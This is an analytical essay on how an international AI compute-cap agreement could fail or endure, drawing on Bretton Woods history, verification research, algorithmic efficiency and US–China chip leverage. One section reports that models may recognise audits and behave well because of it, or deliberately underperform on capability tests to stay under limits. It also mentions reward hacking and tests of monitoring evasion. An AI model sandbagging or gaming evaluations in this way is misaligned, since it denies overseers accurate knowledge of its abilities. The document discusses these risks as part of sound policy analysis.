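Firms could speculate by buying hardware. A developer that expected a cap to end would want as many chips as possible when it ended. If many firms bought chips for this reason, compute would grow faster, which would shorten the response window and help end the cap as they expected. Gan's model cannot show this effect because its compute grows at a fixed rate regardless of what anyone expects.

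Countries outside the agreement are less like speculators, because they would gain most by continuing to develop AI while the members kept pausing. They could buy chips and hire researchers that the members no longer needed. Their progress could still start a run by convincing members that the pause was helping someone else overtake them.

There is little evidence that anyone is hedging against the collapse of an AI agreement, which is unsurprising because no such agreement is in force. Companies also have ordinary commercial reasons to buy chips, so purchase figures do not show which purchases are a hedge. The closest thing to evidence is policy advice. IFP, an American think tank, recommends developing verification technology, but it also wants intelligence agencies to monitor other countries' compute without their cooperation and the United States to extend its lead in AI. These steps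 would prepare the United States for both an agreement and a race, but they are recommendations and do not show what the government is doing. Real hedging might also be secret, as France's withdrawal from the Gold Pool was.

### Can verification steady an agreement?

The strongest case that an AI agreement could suffer a run comes from work on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which are proposed devices attached to AI chips that would prove what the chips had been used for or block forbidden uses. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue that fast detection would leave the first country to cheat with little advantage, because the other country could abandon the restrictions almost immediately.

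Their model gives each country a payoff of 1 if the agreement holds, 1.5 if it wins a race, and 0 if it loses or a catastrophe happens. With a 10% risk of catastrophe, cheating does not pay as long as

1.5 × 0.9 × chance of winning after cheating < 1,

which means a chance below 74%. If detection is so fast that the cheater has only an even chance, cheating is worth 0.675, well below the 1 it gives up.

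The result depends heavily on how much governments value winning. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, the limit falls from 74% to 56%. The model also treats losing to a rival as no worse than a catastrophe that harms both. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably prefer defeat to destruction by AI, which makes racing somewhat more attractive than their figures suggest.

Their argument and Gan's are compatible. In both, fast detection reduces the reward for cheating, but Gan adds that faster detection costs more. Whether verification stabilizes an agreement therefore depends largely on how much it costs. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors working beside a laboratory's staff could use simple methods to make secret training runs extremely difficult. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification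 of Frontier AI*, are more cautious, noting that the available methods vary in maturity and need further research and testing. Nobody has yet run such a system between rival states, so its cost is unknown.

Fast detection also helps less against a run that everyone can see. Aarne and Petrie warn that an agreement based only on verification could collapse suddenly, because members would still own large numbers of unrestricted chips and could immediately use them for forbidden purposes. The danger of such a collapse might discourage members from starting one, much as the cost of leaving the dollar peg was meant to keep Argentina on it.

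The alternative is to build the rules into the chips, so that no member could change them alone. A country could then leave only gradually, by making new chips without the restrictions. But if it found a secret way around the rules, its rivals would still be bound by them. Aarne and Petrie conclude that verification alone would probably be more stable, because a cheater would find it harder to build a large lead.

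They also consider what happens after inspectors discover a violation. Chips may have gone missing through an honest mistake, or a government may have hidden them and kept a plausible excuse. Finding one secret data centre would make the other members wonder how many more there were. By the calculation above, even a small doubt could end a pause in its late stages. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the offending country could rebuild trust by accepting more intrusive inspections for a time. If the chips had the right controls, the members could also disable the missing ones remotely by refusing to renew their operating licences.

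## What happens to a fixed compute limit when AI methods improve?

The official gold price stayed at $35 an ounce from 1934 to 1971 while other prices rose, and the inflation after 1965 did the most damage. A compute cap has a similar weakness because it limits the number of operations in a training run while researchers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation. The same cap therefore permits more capable models every year.

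Inflation made the gold price harder to defend, but better AI methods make a compute cap easier to obey, because developers can build what they want with far less compute than the cap allows. Every member could comply with an agreement that no longer limited anything dangerous, and no crisis would mark when this happened.

### How far a cap drifts

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. In other words, each year a developer needs only a sixth as much compute to reach a given level of capability. After two years, a cap of 10²⁶ operations would therefore admit models that once needed 36 times as much. To hold capability constant, members would have to keep cutting the cap, by an amount that depends heavily on the rate:

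| Efficiency gain per year | Cap needed after one year | Cap needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 10-fold | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ |

A sixfold yearly gain in the efficiency of AI methods is much faster than any inflation the Bretton Woods governments faced. At 6% inflation, a fixed price takes about twelve years to lose half its real value, whereas a sixfold yearly gain doubles what a compute cap permits in less than five months.

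### Why the rate is uncertain

Researchers can measure efficiency directly by training models with old and new methods and comparing the compute each needs to reach the same test score. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) did this with published model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and better designs reduced it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

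That is far below sixfold, partly because the experiments used only public methods, left out the later stages of training, and stopped at 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶. The size of the runs matters because some methods help mainly in large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a design that saves 10% at 10²⁰ operations but makes a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient.

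Researchers can instead compare the test results of released models with the compute that went into them. But developers usually don't disclose how much they used, so researchers have to estimate it. If they overestimate the compute behind recent models, they will underestimate how much methods have improved.

The rate at which methods improve can also change abruptly. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years. Larger training runs also reduce the loss, so the acceleration does not reflect better methods alone. *gw's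 Shortform* (gw, 2026), a forum post, suggests that OpenAI had neglected pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the faster pace may not last, but it would still have disrupted any schedule for lowering the compute limit that governments had based on the earlier trend.

### Frontier models under 10²⁶ operations

The drift is already happening. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A cap at that level would have allowed all of these models.

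机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports Kaplan's view that a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run. Compute would still matter, because developers also use it to run experiments and generate training data. A limit on the total number of chips would restrict that work, but a limit on each run would not.

California's AI safety law, SB 53, uses 10²⁶ operations as a threshold for its duties. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic has proposed since June that regulators lower such thresholds to 10²⁵. Anthropic expects the change to affect it more than most competitors because it believes its training is unusually efficient.

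"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and in a discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶. The disclosure is also weaker evidence against the cap of 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues propose, which is a hundred times lower. But the disclosure suggests that any cap would need to be lowered sooner than its designers had assumed.

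### Limiting capability instead of compute

If compute is a poor guide to what a model can do, an agreement could instead limit a measured property of the model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for using pretraining loss as a shared measure. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models. Better pretraining methods would not loosen this limit as they would a compute cap, because a method that gets more from the same compute also lowers the loss.

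Kaplan objects that the loss misses gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards good results. The figures in 机器之心's account show how much it can miss. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many tests into one scale:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
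|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A rule against going below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. The rule would also encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier because a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat.

Developers could also make the loss look worse than it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme case of a model that never uses the letter Z. It could be highly capable, but its measured loss would be infinite. Losses are difficult to compare between companies even when nobody cheats. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's,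 which lowers their loss per piece.

Kaplan would keep the loss as an early warning and add a combined capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research and how involved people remain. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would test unreleased models, and a company would wait some days before using a new model for research.

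### What capability tests can miss

A compute cap applies before training, but a capability test can find a dangerous ability only after the model has it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) adds that tests cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. It proposes keeping a compute threshold as the trigger and using broad tests to adjust it. When a model matched existing performance with less compute, an expert panel would lower the threshold, leaving a wide margin for error.

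Both uses of tests depend on models showing what they can do. In Kaplan's data from automated audits of four Claude models, the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest, which suggests that stronger pretraining makes models behave better. But the largest model also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved well because it recognised the audit. A model that recognised a capability test could likewise perform below its ability and stay under a limit. Pachocki expects this awareness to increase. Auditors can give a model extra training to bring out hidden abilities, as Larsen and colleagues suggest, but they can't be sure they have found them all.

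Kaplan argues that companies would find it harder to manipulate a capability score than a loss, because a model that scores badly on real tasks is also a worse product. That protection would be weaker in an agreement between states, because a government that had secretly built a model for its armed forces would not lose customers if the model scored badly.

Inspectors would also need access to information that developers guard closely. In 2026, the evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Before METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers. The United States and China would each have more reason than Anthropic did to worry about what the other's inspectors might learn.

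### Could an agreement slow the research?

Members could try to slow the drift by limiting research, as the ban proposed by Scher and colleagues is meant to do. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes in more detail how auditors might check a limit on research within companies. Each company would log who ran each computing job, on which chips, and with what code and data. People and AI systems would sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. Dean and Larsen think extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat.

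In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a summary for the AI Futures Project, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. In their example, research that improves capabilities falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%.

The limit would also restrict useful work. Dean and Larsen count any job that improves capabilities toward the limit, even if it makes models safer. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count harmless research by mistake than miss research that speeds up AI, because companies would relabel their projects to escape a narrow definition. Companies would also have to show auditors their code and plans.

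Small experiments would remain hard to police. Scher and colleagues would allow up to 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities, enough to complete one of Patel and Han's largest runs in about 26 minutes. Davidson's point about scale makes this somewhat less worrying, since researchers would need large experiments to confirm the methods that help most in large runs. But AI systems are also starting to do this research. Scher and colleagues expected to monitor at most tens of thousands of skilled people. Their agreement would let everyone keep using existing models, so inspectors would also have to monitor what those models were working on.

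Research limits help a great deal even if they work only partly. If they cut the yearly gain from sixfold to twofold, a cap would allow four times as much after two years instead of 36 times. They would also reduce what Larsen and colleagues call an overhang, the store of improvements that developers discover but cannot use under a compute limit. A developer that broke the cap could apply all these improvements at once. That would further shorten the time other members had to respond, which growing compute already shortens in Gan's model.

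### A lower cap is harder to enforce

Even if the drift were slower, members would eventually have to lower the cap, and violations of a lower cap are harder to find because they require fewer chips. At the speed assumed earlier, 25,000 chips take about 116 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. In the same time, about 4,200 chips could reach a cap of 1.7 × 10²⁵, and about 700 could reach a cap of 2.8 × 10²⁴.

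Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that satellites reliably detect facilities with more than about 10,000 H100s but may miss smaller ones. One year of sixfold progress would therefore shrink the smallest serious violation from a size satellites can detect to one they might miss. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden facilities would fail before other parts of enforcement. Members could make the search easier by starting early and tracking every new chip from the factory. They would then need to find only the chips that owners had hidden before the agreement began.

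### Why governments changed parities too late

The IMF's rules allowed governments to change a fixed exchange rate, but only to correct a "fundamental disequilibrium". By the time the evidence for one was strong enough, traders could see it too. A finance minister who admitted that a devaluation was possible would have given them a reason to sell the currency immediately. Governments therefore denied that they would devalue and waited, which made the eventual change larger and more profitable to anticipate. Britain held the pound at $2.80 for eighteen years and then devalued it by 14% over a weekend.

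Small changes would have been easier to announce. If investors expected a currency to fall 0.5% within a month, the central bank would need to add about 6 percentage points to its annual interest rate to keep them from selling, compared with about 170 points if they expected a 14% fall. Greece let the drachma slide slowly, which gave traders less to gain from any one step. But a sliding currency gave firms and workers less of the stability that a fixed one promises. Keeping a compute cap at one number has no such value, so members of an AI agreement would lose less by changing the cap often.

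### Would a lower cap set off a rush to train?

No international agreement has yet lowered a compute cap, so the effects can only be inferred from developers' incentives. Suppose members cut a cap of 10²⁶ operations sixfold once a year. Just before the cut, a developer could combine almost a year of better methods with the old limit to build a model equivalent to one that took nearly 6 × 10²⁶ operations at the start of the year. Just after the cut, the best permitted model would be equivalent to one that took 10²⁶ operations at the start of the year. Developers could keep models built before the cut, so they would all want to finish their largest runs just before it.

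Monthly cuts would remove most of this reward. Cutting the cap by about 14% a month lowers it as much over a year as one sixfold cut, but finishing a run just before a monthly cut would gain a developer only about 16% in effective compute. The rules would also have to apply the cap in force when a run finishes. If they applied the cap in force when it starts, developers could begin long runs just before each cut and continue them afterwards.

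A rush to train before the limit was cut would be slower than a run on a currency, because a developer needs thousands of chips for months, while a trader could sell pounds with a telephone call. If large training runs required approval, members could stop approving them as soon as they began to discuss a cut. Developers might still keep chips idle in case a cut was coming, and a government might press for approval of its own companies' training runs before agreeing to a cut.

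A fixed schedule of small cuts would leave less to speculate about, but the members would have to revise it if methods improved faster or slower than expected. They would then need to agree on an uncertain estimate of progress, and each could favour the one that suited its own developers. With a cap of 10²⁶, a panel's estimate of twofold progress would imply a limit of 5 × 10²⁵ for the next year, while an estimate of sixfold progress would imply 1.7 × 10²⁵. Any developer planning a training run between those sizes would have a reason to finish it before the lower limit could take effect.

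## What if the strongest member of an AI agreement changes its mind?

In 1965 Bretton Woods depended on the United States keeping its inflation low, and no other member could make it do so. An AI agreement would also depend heavily on the United States, because most of the world's AI compute is on its territory and its government can restrict who buys more. Most countries therefore have at least as little leverage over the United States as its Bretton Woods partners had. But the US lead over China is much smaller in AI models than in compute, so China could break an AI agreement by itself.

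### Who controls the chips?

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. By comparison, the United States held 43% of the world's monetary gold in March 1961. Europe is far behind, and Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that it will have only about 5% of world compute by 2031.

American companies design the leading chips but mostly do not make them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute and that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. TSMC prints the circuits with lithography machines, the most advanced of which come only from the Dutch company ASML. South Korean firms make much of the high-bandwidth memory that supplies the chips with data. American control over chips therefore depends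 on the cooperation of several other governments, whereas the gold behind the dollar was in American vaults.

China's main chip designer is Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million, and that each Huawei chip has, on paper, about a seventh of the computing power of an Nvidia chip. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, and export controls keep the best lithography machines out of China. Epoch AI expects the gap to last until at least 2030.

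The size of the American advantage depends on what one compares. The last row below comes from satellite images and public documents that Cottier and Bye (2026) used in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*:

| Comparison | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI compute since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | 7 to 1 |
| Output of Nvidia and Huawei in 2026, in H100 equivalents | 23 million | 880,000 | 26 to 1 |
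| Capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre, and of Huawei's Horinger site | 100 | 7 | 14 to 1 |

Smuggling makes the Chinese figures uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents of compute were smuggled into China through 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China.

### One hegemon or two?

The United States is the sole hegemon in chips, though it leads a group of suppliers and does not own the whole supply chain. The United States and China are much closer in models, where Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts the American lead at six to nine months. Parekh's *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (2026) attributes the short lead partly to Chinese developers using smuggled Nvidia chips, renting others in nearby countries, and training their models on the outputs of American ones.

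China can also put pressure on the United States. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that China cut off supplies of rare earth minerals and magnets, which American manufacturers need. Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, said that the United States had to resume selling Nvidia chips to China to get the shipments restarted.

The monetary record applies most directly to an agreement between the United States and the countries that buy its chips. The weak point of that agreement would be the conduct of the United States, as it was in the monetary system after 1965. In an agreement between the United States and China, either country could end the agreement, and neither could force the other to stay. Closer rivals also have less time to respond to a breakout, as Gan's model showed. The nearest monetary parallel is May 1971, when Germany stopped buying dollars and the United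 States could not make it continue.

### How Washington and Beijing used their control in 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order on AI that, as the Center for American Progress points out, expressly declined to authorise mandatory licensing of new models. Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale, so the order led to a worldwide shutdown.

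The United States had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model, according to Lawfare. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) also considers it new to treat access to a model as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls the export regulations a "strained fit". The order applied to foreigners living in the United States, according to Just Security.

Two weeks later, Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5, Tech Policy Press reported in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Both models returned on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026).

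Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) summed up the message to other countries as "Don't build your future on U.S. AI." In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), a technology industry source predicted that foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI, and other industry sources said the order was complicating relations with allies. These sources had an interest in lighter controls and were describing what allies might think, so their remarks are weaker evidence than a statement or a cancelled contract from an allied government would be.

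On 16 October, China proposed its own controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would restrict the deployment of certain models overseas. It would not restrict foreigners who use Chinese models through websites, apps or programming interfaces, and it would exempt technology already released as open source. In those respects it is much narrower than the American order of June. But if the draft takes effect, both leading states will have a legal means of withholding AI from other countries.

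### What chip partnerships offer

The United States has been signing agreements that give other countries access to its chips. CSIS's *Turning the AI Revolution into Dollar Dominance* describes those with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, whose state-run companies G42 and Humain may now buy leading-edge chips. The Emirates promised to invest $1.4 trillion and accepted safeguards against passing the chips on to others. Trade agreements with Malaysia, Cambodia, Ecuador, Argentina and Thailand require those countries to align with American export controls and restrict dealings with sanctioned parties. In return, Malaysia gets easier defence trade and preferential licensing.

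Other writers want a wider group. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. *AI Exports and the Dream of a "Tech West"* (Fedasiuk, 2026) calls for the United States to supply advanced compute to the world, except China.

These partnerships are meant to expand AI, and none of the terms CSIS describes limits what a member may build or stops the United States from withholding chips later. A country that builds a $10 billion data centre for American chips is therefore trusting future American governments to keep supplying it.

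In the CSIS article, Navin Girishankar would also require countries that receive the chips to charge for their AI exports in dollars, as oil exporters came to do after the dollar lost its link to gold. He warns that omitting this condition would be like letting the gold standard collapse without a replacement. The condition would create steady demand for dollars, but it would also give the United States' customers another reason to look for other suppliers.

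### When leverage drives customers away

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, model how countries respond when they expect this kind of pressure. A hegemon supplies something valuable and threatens to withhold it unless the buyer makes payments or political concessions. The buyer will agree to anything that costs less than being cut off, so

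most the hegemon can demand = value with access – value without access.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a country would earn 10 a year using the hegemon's chips and 4 using its own. The hegemon can demand 6, which leaves the country with the 4 it would have earned anyway. If the hegemon's chips improve, the country is no better off, because the hegemon takes the whole gain. The country can keep more only by raising the value of its own chips.

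Suppose the country's chip industry improves with practice, so that it could earn 6 from its own chips if it banned foreign ones. It would then keep 6 instead of 4, but the hegemon would get nothing, and their combined total would fall from 10 to 6. In Clayton and colleagues' basic model, every country cuts itself off in this way. All of them end up worse off than if there had been no hegemon, because a shared system works better the more countries use it. Clayton and colleagues regard complete separation as an extreme case, and their general model predicts only a tendency towards it.

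The hegemon can do better by limiting its own demands. If it promises to take no more than a fifth of what the country earns with its chips, the country keeps 8 and has no reason to ban them, and the hegemon gets 2 instead of nothing. Clayton and colleagues suggest this is one reason powerful states set up bodies such as the IMF and the World Trade Organization, whose rules restrict their founders too.

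The argument rests on strong assumptions. There is only one hegemon, and nobody can coerce it. Other countries choose their policies before the hegemon makes its demands and cannot change them afterwards. They can only accept or refuse a single offer. China's rare earth controls already break the assumption that nobody can coerce the hegemon. Clayton and colleagues apply the theory to financial services, where they find that much of American power lies, but do not test it on AI chips.

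The theory also assumes that the hegemon keeps its promise, and it explains less well why a hegemon would keep such a promise than why it would make one. In the example, a country that trusted the promise and neglected its own chips would still earn only 4 without access, so the hegemon could then break its word and demand 6. The American promise on gold had the same weakness, as governments that had accumulated dollars found in 1971.

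### Are countries building substitutes?

China's behaviour fits the theory best. In 2025 its regulators banned purchases of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia was allowed to sell there. According to IFP, the stated aim was to promote domestic alternatives. China has also set up a state fund worth about $138 billion for AI, semiconductors and other advanced technology, according to King's College London's *Will China win the AI race?* But its plan to lead the world in AI dates from 2017, five years before the first broad American controls on advanced chips. American pressure has probably strengthened a policy that China would have pursued anyway.

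Export controls give China a stronger motive to make substitutes for foreign chips, but they also withhold some of what it needs to make them. The results are modest so far. Huawei's best chip has roughly half the arithmetic performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made memory, its output might stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

Elsewhere the evidence is mixed. The Gulf states are becoming more dependent on American chips, which is consistent with expecting the supply to continue. New data centres in Europe would protect European users from losing access to computers abroad, but they would replace American hardware only if their chips came from somewhere else.

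Clayton and colleagues find that a hegemon's power rises steeply as it approaches complete control of supply. A hegemon whose share falls from 95% to 85% loses a great deal of power, because the extra 10% available elsewhere can be enough for a medium-sized economy to manage without the hegemon. Nvidia will make about 96% of the compute that it and Huawei produce in 2026. Huawei would need to make about 4.6 times as much as planned to reach 15% of the total, and it would have to export some of it to give other countries a choice.

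Models are easier to replace than chips. A foreign company that lost access to Claude in June could turn to a Chinese model perhaps six to nine months behind. American leverage is therefore strong over chips, where substitutes take a decade to build, and much weaker over models, where the Commerce Department used it in June.

America's partners had no good substitute for the dollar either, and they also depended on American protection. Germany resented importing American inflation but did not convert its dollars to gold, partly because it needed American troops. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands are in a similar position today when the United States asks them to give up sales to China. Protection can keep a reluctant partner cooperating for years, but it did not stop Germany from floating the mark in 1971. It also gives the United States no leverage over China, which does not depend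 on it.

### Exemption, displacement and reversal

A leading member can damage an agreement by exempting itself, as the United States did when it put its own goals ahead of stable prices. On Epoch AI's figures, a compute cap that the United States ignored would leave most of the world's AI compute unrestricted, even if every other country complied. The exemption might look reasonable at first, since a government could claim it for national defence or for the joint allied project that Belfield proposes.

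A leader can also lose its position. The American share of monetary gold fell by a third in less than seven years, but nothing comparable is happening in compute. Europe 2031 assumes that China's share of compute will rise only from about 11% to 15% by 2031. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the United States could slow its frontier development without losing its main advantage, which is having about nine times as much compute rather than being a few months ahead in research.

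Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while American companies kept theirs separate. If five companies split the American total equally, each would have only 1.8 times as much compute as China. A leader with most of the world's chips can therefore still fear that a rival will overtake it, and that may be enough to make it leave an agreement.

Sudden reversals of policy are the most immediate danger, judging by the past two years:

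| Date | American decision |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, which limits exports of chips and the weights of advanced models |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration drops the rule |
| December 2025 | It announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to China |
| 2 June 2026 | An executive order disclaims any licensing of new models |
| 12 June 2026 | The Commerce Department restricts two Anthropic models |
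| November 2026 | The government tightens controls on China's access to chips |

*China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire) describes the H200 as the most powerful AI chip the United States had ever approved for sale to China. Less than a year later, US policy was moving toward tighter restrictions. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had ended up in China, and that Congress was preparing further laws. On 2 December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* still described the United States as choosing between deals with China and strict enforcement of its controls.

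Only the May 2025 decision followed a change of president. The same administration made all the later ones while trying to sell American technology, restrain China and limit dangerous models. An agreement could survive an election and still fail when one of these aims took priority over another. Countries that pegged their currencies to the dollar could watch American inflation rise for six years before Nixon acted, but in June 2026 the policy on models changed in ten days.

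### Can a dominant state hold an agreement together?

If Kindleberger was right that a stable system needs a leader, a dominant state is an advantage. The United States could extend Belfield's bargain by offering chips only to countries that accept limits on AI. Several countries have already accepted American conditions on technology in trade agreements. The United States would only need to persuade governments that chips are worth more than the freedom to build AI without limits, even if some doubted that advanced AI is dangerous.

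This is the best argument for wanting a hegemon, and it is convincing for most countries as long as there are no other good chips. But the United States would rely on the same leverage for every demand. In the earlier example, access was worth 6 to the buyer. Suppose the country would lose 3 by complying with AI limits and 4 by charging for its exports in dollars. It would accept either condition alone, but it would give up the chips if the United States insisted on both. Commercial and monetary demands would therefore reduce what the United States could ask for on safety.

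Leverage over buyers also does not restrain the leader. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in principle restrain the United States, which needs TSMC's chips and ASML's machines for its own data centres. If an American government broke a cap, a threat to withhold them would be far stronger than anything France could do with its dollars in 1965. But Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence against China, so making that threat would be very risky.

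## How could an AI agreement be built to last?

Governments can write an AI agreement that is easier to keep, less rewarding to break, and able to survive a single failure, although no treaty text can force the United States or China to keep a promise it has come to regret. Six design features could help, and each addresses a problem that arose in the Gold Pool, Bretton Woods or the ERM. Research on treaties offers evidence for several of them, but applying them to AI is mostly inference because no state has yet lived under such an agreement.

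### Limits that change by rule

Under Bretton Woods, a government had to admit failure before it could change a parity, so changes came late. Members of an AI agreement would have to lower their compute cap regularly as methods improved, and every reduction could start an argument. They could avoid many of these arguments by agreeing on a formula at the start. A panel might measure each month how much compute developers need to reach a standard set of test scores, and the cap would fall in proportion unless members voted to stop it. If lowering the cap required a vote instead, a member that wanted a loose cap could keep it by blocking the vote.

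The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is an encouraging precedent. It began with a timetable for halving the use of the main chemicals. Its members can tighten those limits by a two-thirds vote, and the new limits bind even members that voted against them. In 1990 the members replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out. Their task was easier than an AI agreement's would be, though, because chemical companies were already developing substitutes.

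*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would let the head of a new international agency change the compute thresholds immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless a majority of a 15-member council approved it. This is fast, but the United States and China would each have one vote and no veto, so other countries could lower the limits on both against their wishes. Both would probably find it easier to accept a formula they had approved in advance.

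Governments often limit how long the whole agreement lasts instead. In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos (2016) reports that most agreements in a random sample have a finite duration, including over 80% of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones. *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, also by Koremenos, finds that governments are more likely to limit an agreement's duration when they are less certain how it will turn out. For example, coffee-producing and coffee-consuming countries signed a fixed-term agreement in 1962 and changed its export quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983.

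A fixed end date suits a coffee agreement better than an AI agreement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that developers who expected a cap to expire could spend the last months preparing for a burst of training. Finke still recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. If members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Keeping the existing limits in force until members agreed on new ones would be safer, though some governments might then refuse to join for fear that they could never leave.

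A formula would not settle how to measure progress. In Koremenos's model in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, renegotiation helps because members learn from experience how an agreement divides its benefits, but random variation in the results makes renegotiation less attractive. Test scores for AI models vary for many reasons besides better methods, so members could draw different conclusions from the same year of data.

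### An escape clause with a price

Britain held the pound at $2.80 for too long partly because devaluing it was so disruptive. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, ask how large the penalty for using an escape clause should be. In their model, two governments have agreed to keep tariffs low, but each faces unpredictable pressure at home to protect its industries. A government can break the rule temporarily without retaliation from the other if it accepts a penalty agreed in advance.

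A simplified example shows why the price of using an escape clause must be moderate. Suppose that staying in the agreement is worth 10 to a government. If the clause costs 1, the government will use it whenever breaking the rule would gain it more than 1, and the agreement will achieve little. If the clause costs 6, the government will save it for serious trouble. If the clause costs 12, the government will never use it, and will instead leave the agreement once breaking the rule would gain it more than 10.

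Trade law fits this account. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the forerunner of the World Trade Organization, a government that used the main escape clause had to compensate foreign exporters or accept retaliation. Governments used it only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used the less burdensome rules against "dumping", or selling exports at unfairly low prices, more than 2,000 times after 1970. Negotiators later made the escape clause less burdensome by ruling out retaliation for the first three years. These figures are good evidence that the burden of using a rule affects how often governments use it, but they do not show how long the agreement would have lasted without the clause.

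Rosendorff and Milner's account of Bretton Woods is less convincing. They argue that governments devalued too often because the conditions for doing so were vague, yet the leading industrial countries rarely devalued between 1949 and 1967. The ERM fits their broader argument better. As monetary union approached, its members became less willing to adjust their parities, and in 1992 Britain and Italy left.

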